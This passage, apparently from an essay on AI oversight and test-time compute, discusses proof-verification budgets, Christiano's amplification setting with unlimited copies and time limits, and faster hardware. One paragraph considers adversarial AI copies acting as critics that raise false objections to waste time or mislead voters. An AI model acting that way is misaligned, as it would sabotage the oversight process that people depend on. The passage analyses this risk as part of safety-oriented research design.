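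A developer can also save compute by choosing what to check. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that checking every intermediate step on a mathematics benchmark took 64 calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Filtering the steps first and checking only the promising ones took 44.8 calls and gave 55.2% accuracy.

For long proofs, Shao and colleagues did far more checking. They began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks in total. They then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. If each of the 512 new proofs in a round also gets 64 checks, a problem can take about half a million checks over 16 rounds. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of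 the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Voting was not an option here because a program can't match proofs that are worded differently. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's judgement. The result shows that heavy checking can work, but Shao and colleagues did not test whether fewer checks and more proofs would have done as well with the same compute.

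### Unlimited copies and a fixed deadline

Christiano's setting allows any number of copies of the agent, but his example limits the whole process to a day and each run to a second. A builder can't lengthen a run, but can fit 86,400 of them in a row into the day. The later runs help only if each one can read its predecessor's notes and still have part of its second left to continue the work.

Christiano's rules also allow separate critics, but this requires more copies, any of which might be adversarial. If 1% of copies are adversarial, the chance of drawing at least one rises from about 3% with three copies to 11% with twelve. An adversarial critic can raise false objections that take up the author's time or mislead the voters, even though it has no proposal of its own to promote.

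With unlimited copies, a builder no longer has to choose between solving and checking, and 64 checks in parallel take no longer than one. But each round of revision still has to wait for the checks before it, so extra copies can make each round larger without fitting more rounds into a day. Suppose writing, checking and revising each take an hour. After writing and checking the first proofs, the builder can finish 11 rounds of revision and checking within a day. The 16 rounds that Shao and colleagues allowed would take 34 hours in total.

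In practice, the number of copies is limited too, because a developer has to pay for them during training, even with distillation. Any thinking time the copies can't replace still counts as lost capability in Christiano's balance condition.

Faster processors could help with work that extra copies can't speed up. Liu and colleagues call for hardware that runs sequential steps faster, instead of only running more steps at once. If a developer defines an agent by its token limit rather than by time, a processor that is twice as fast halves the time the agent needs without changing the agent. In the hour-long example, three language models could then do all their original thinking in 30 minutes and have 30 minutes left for the discussion, which would take only 16. A human reviewer in the same discussion would still need the full 32 minutes.
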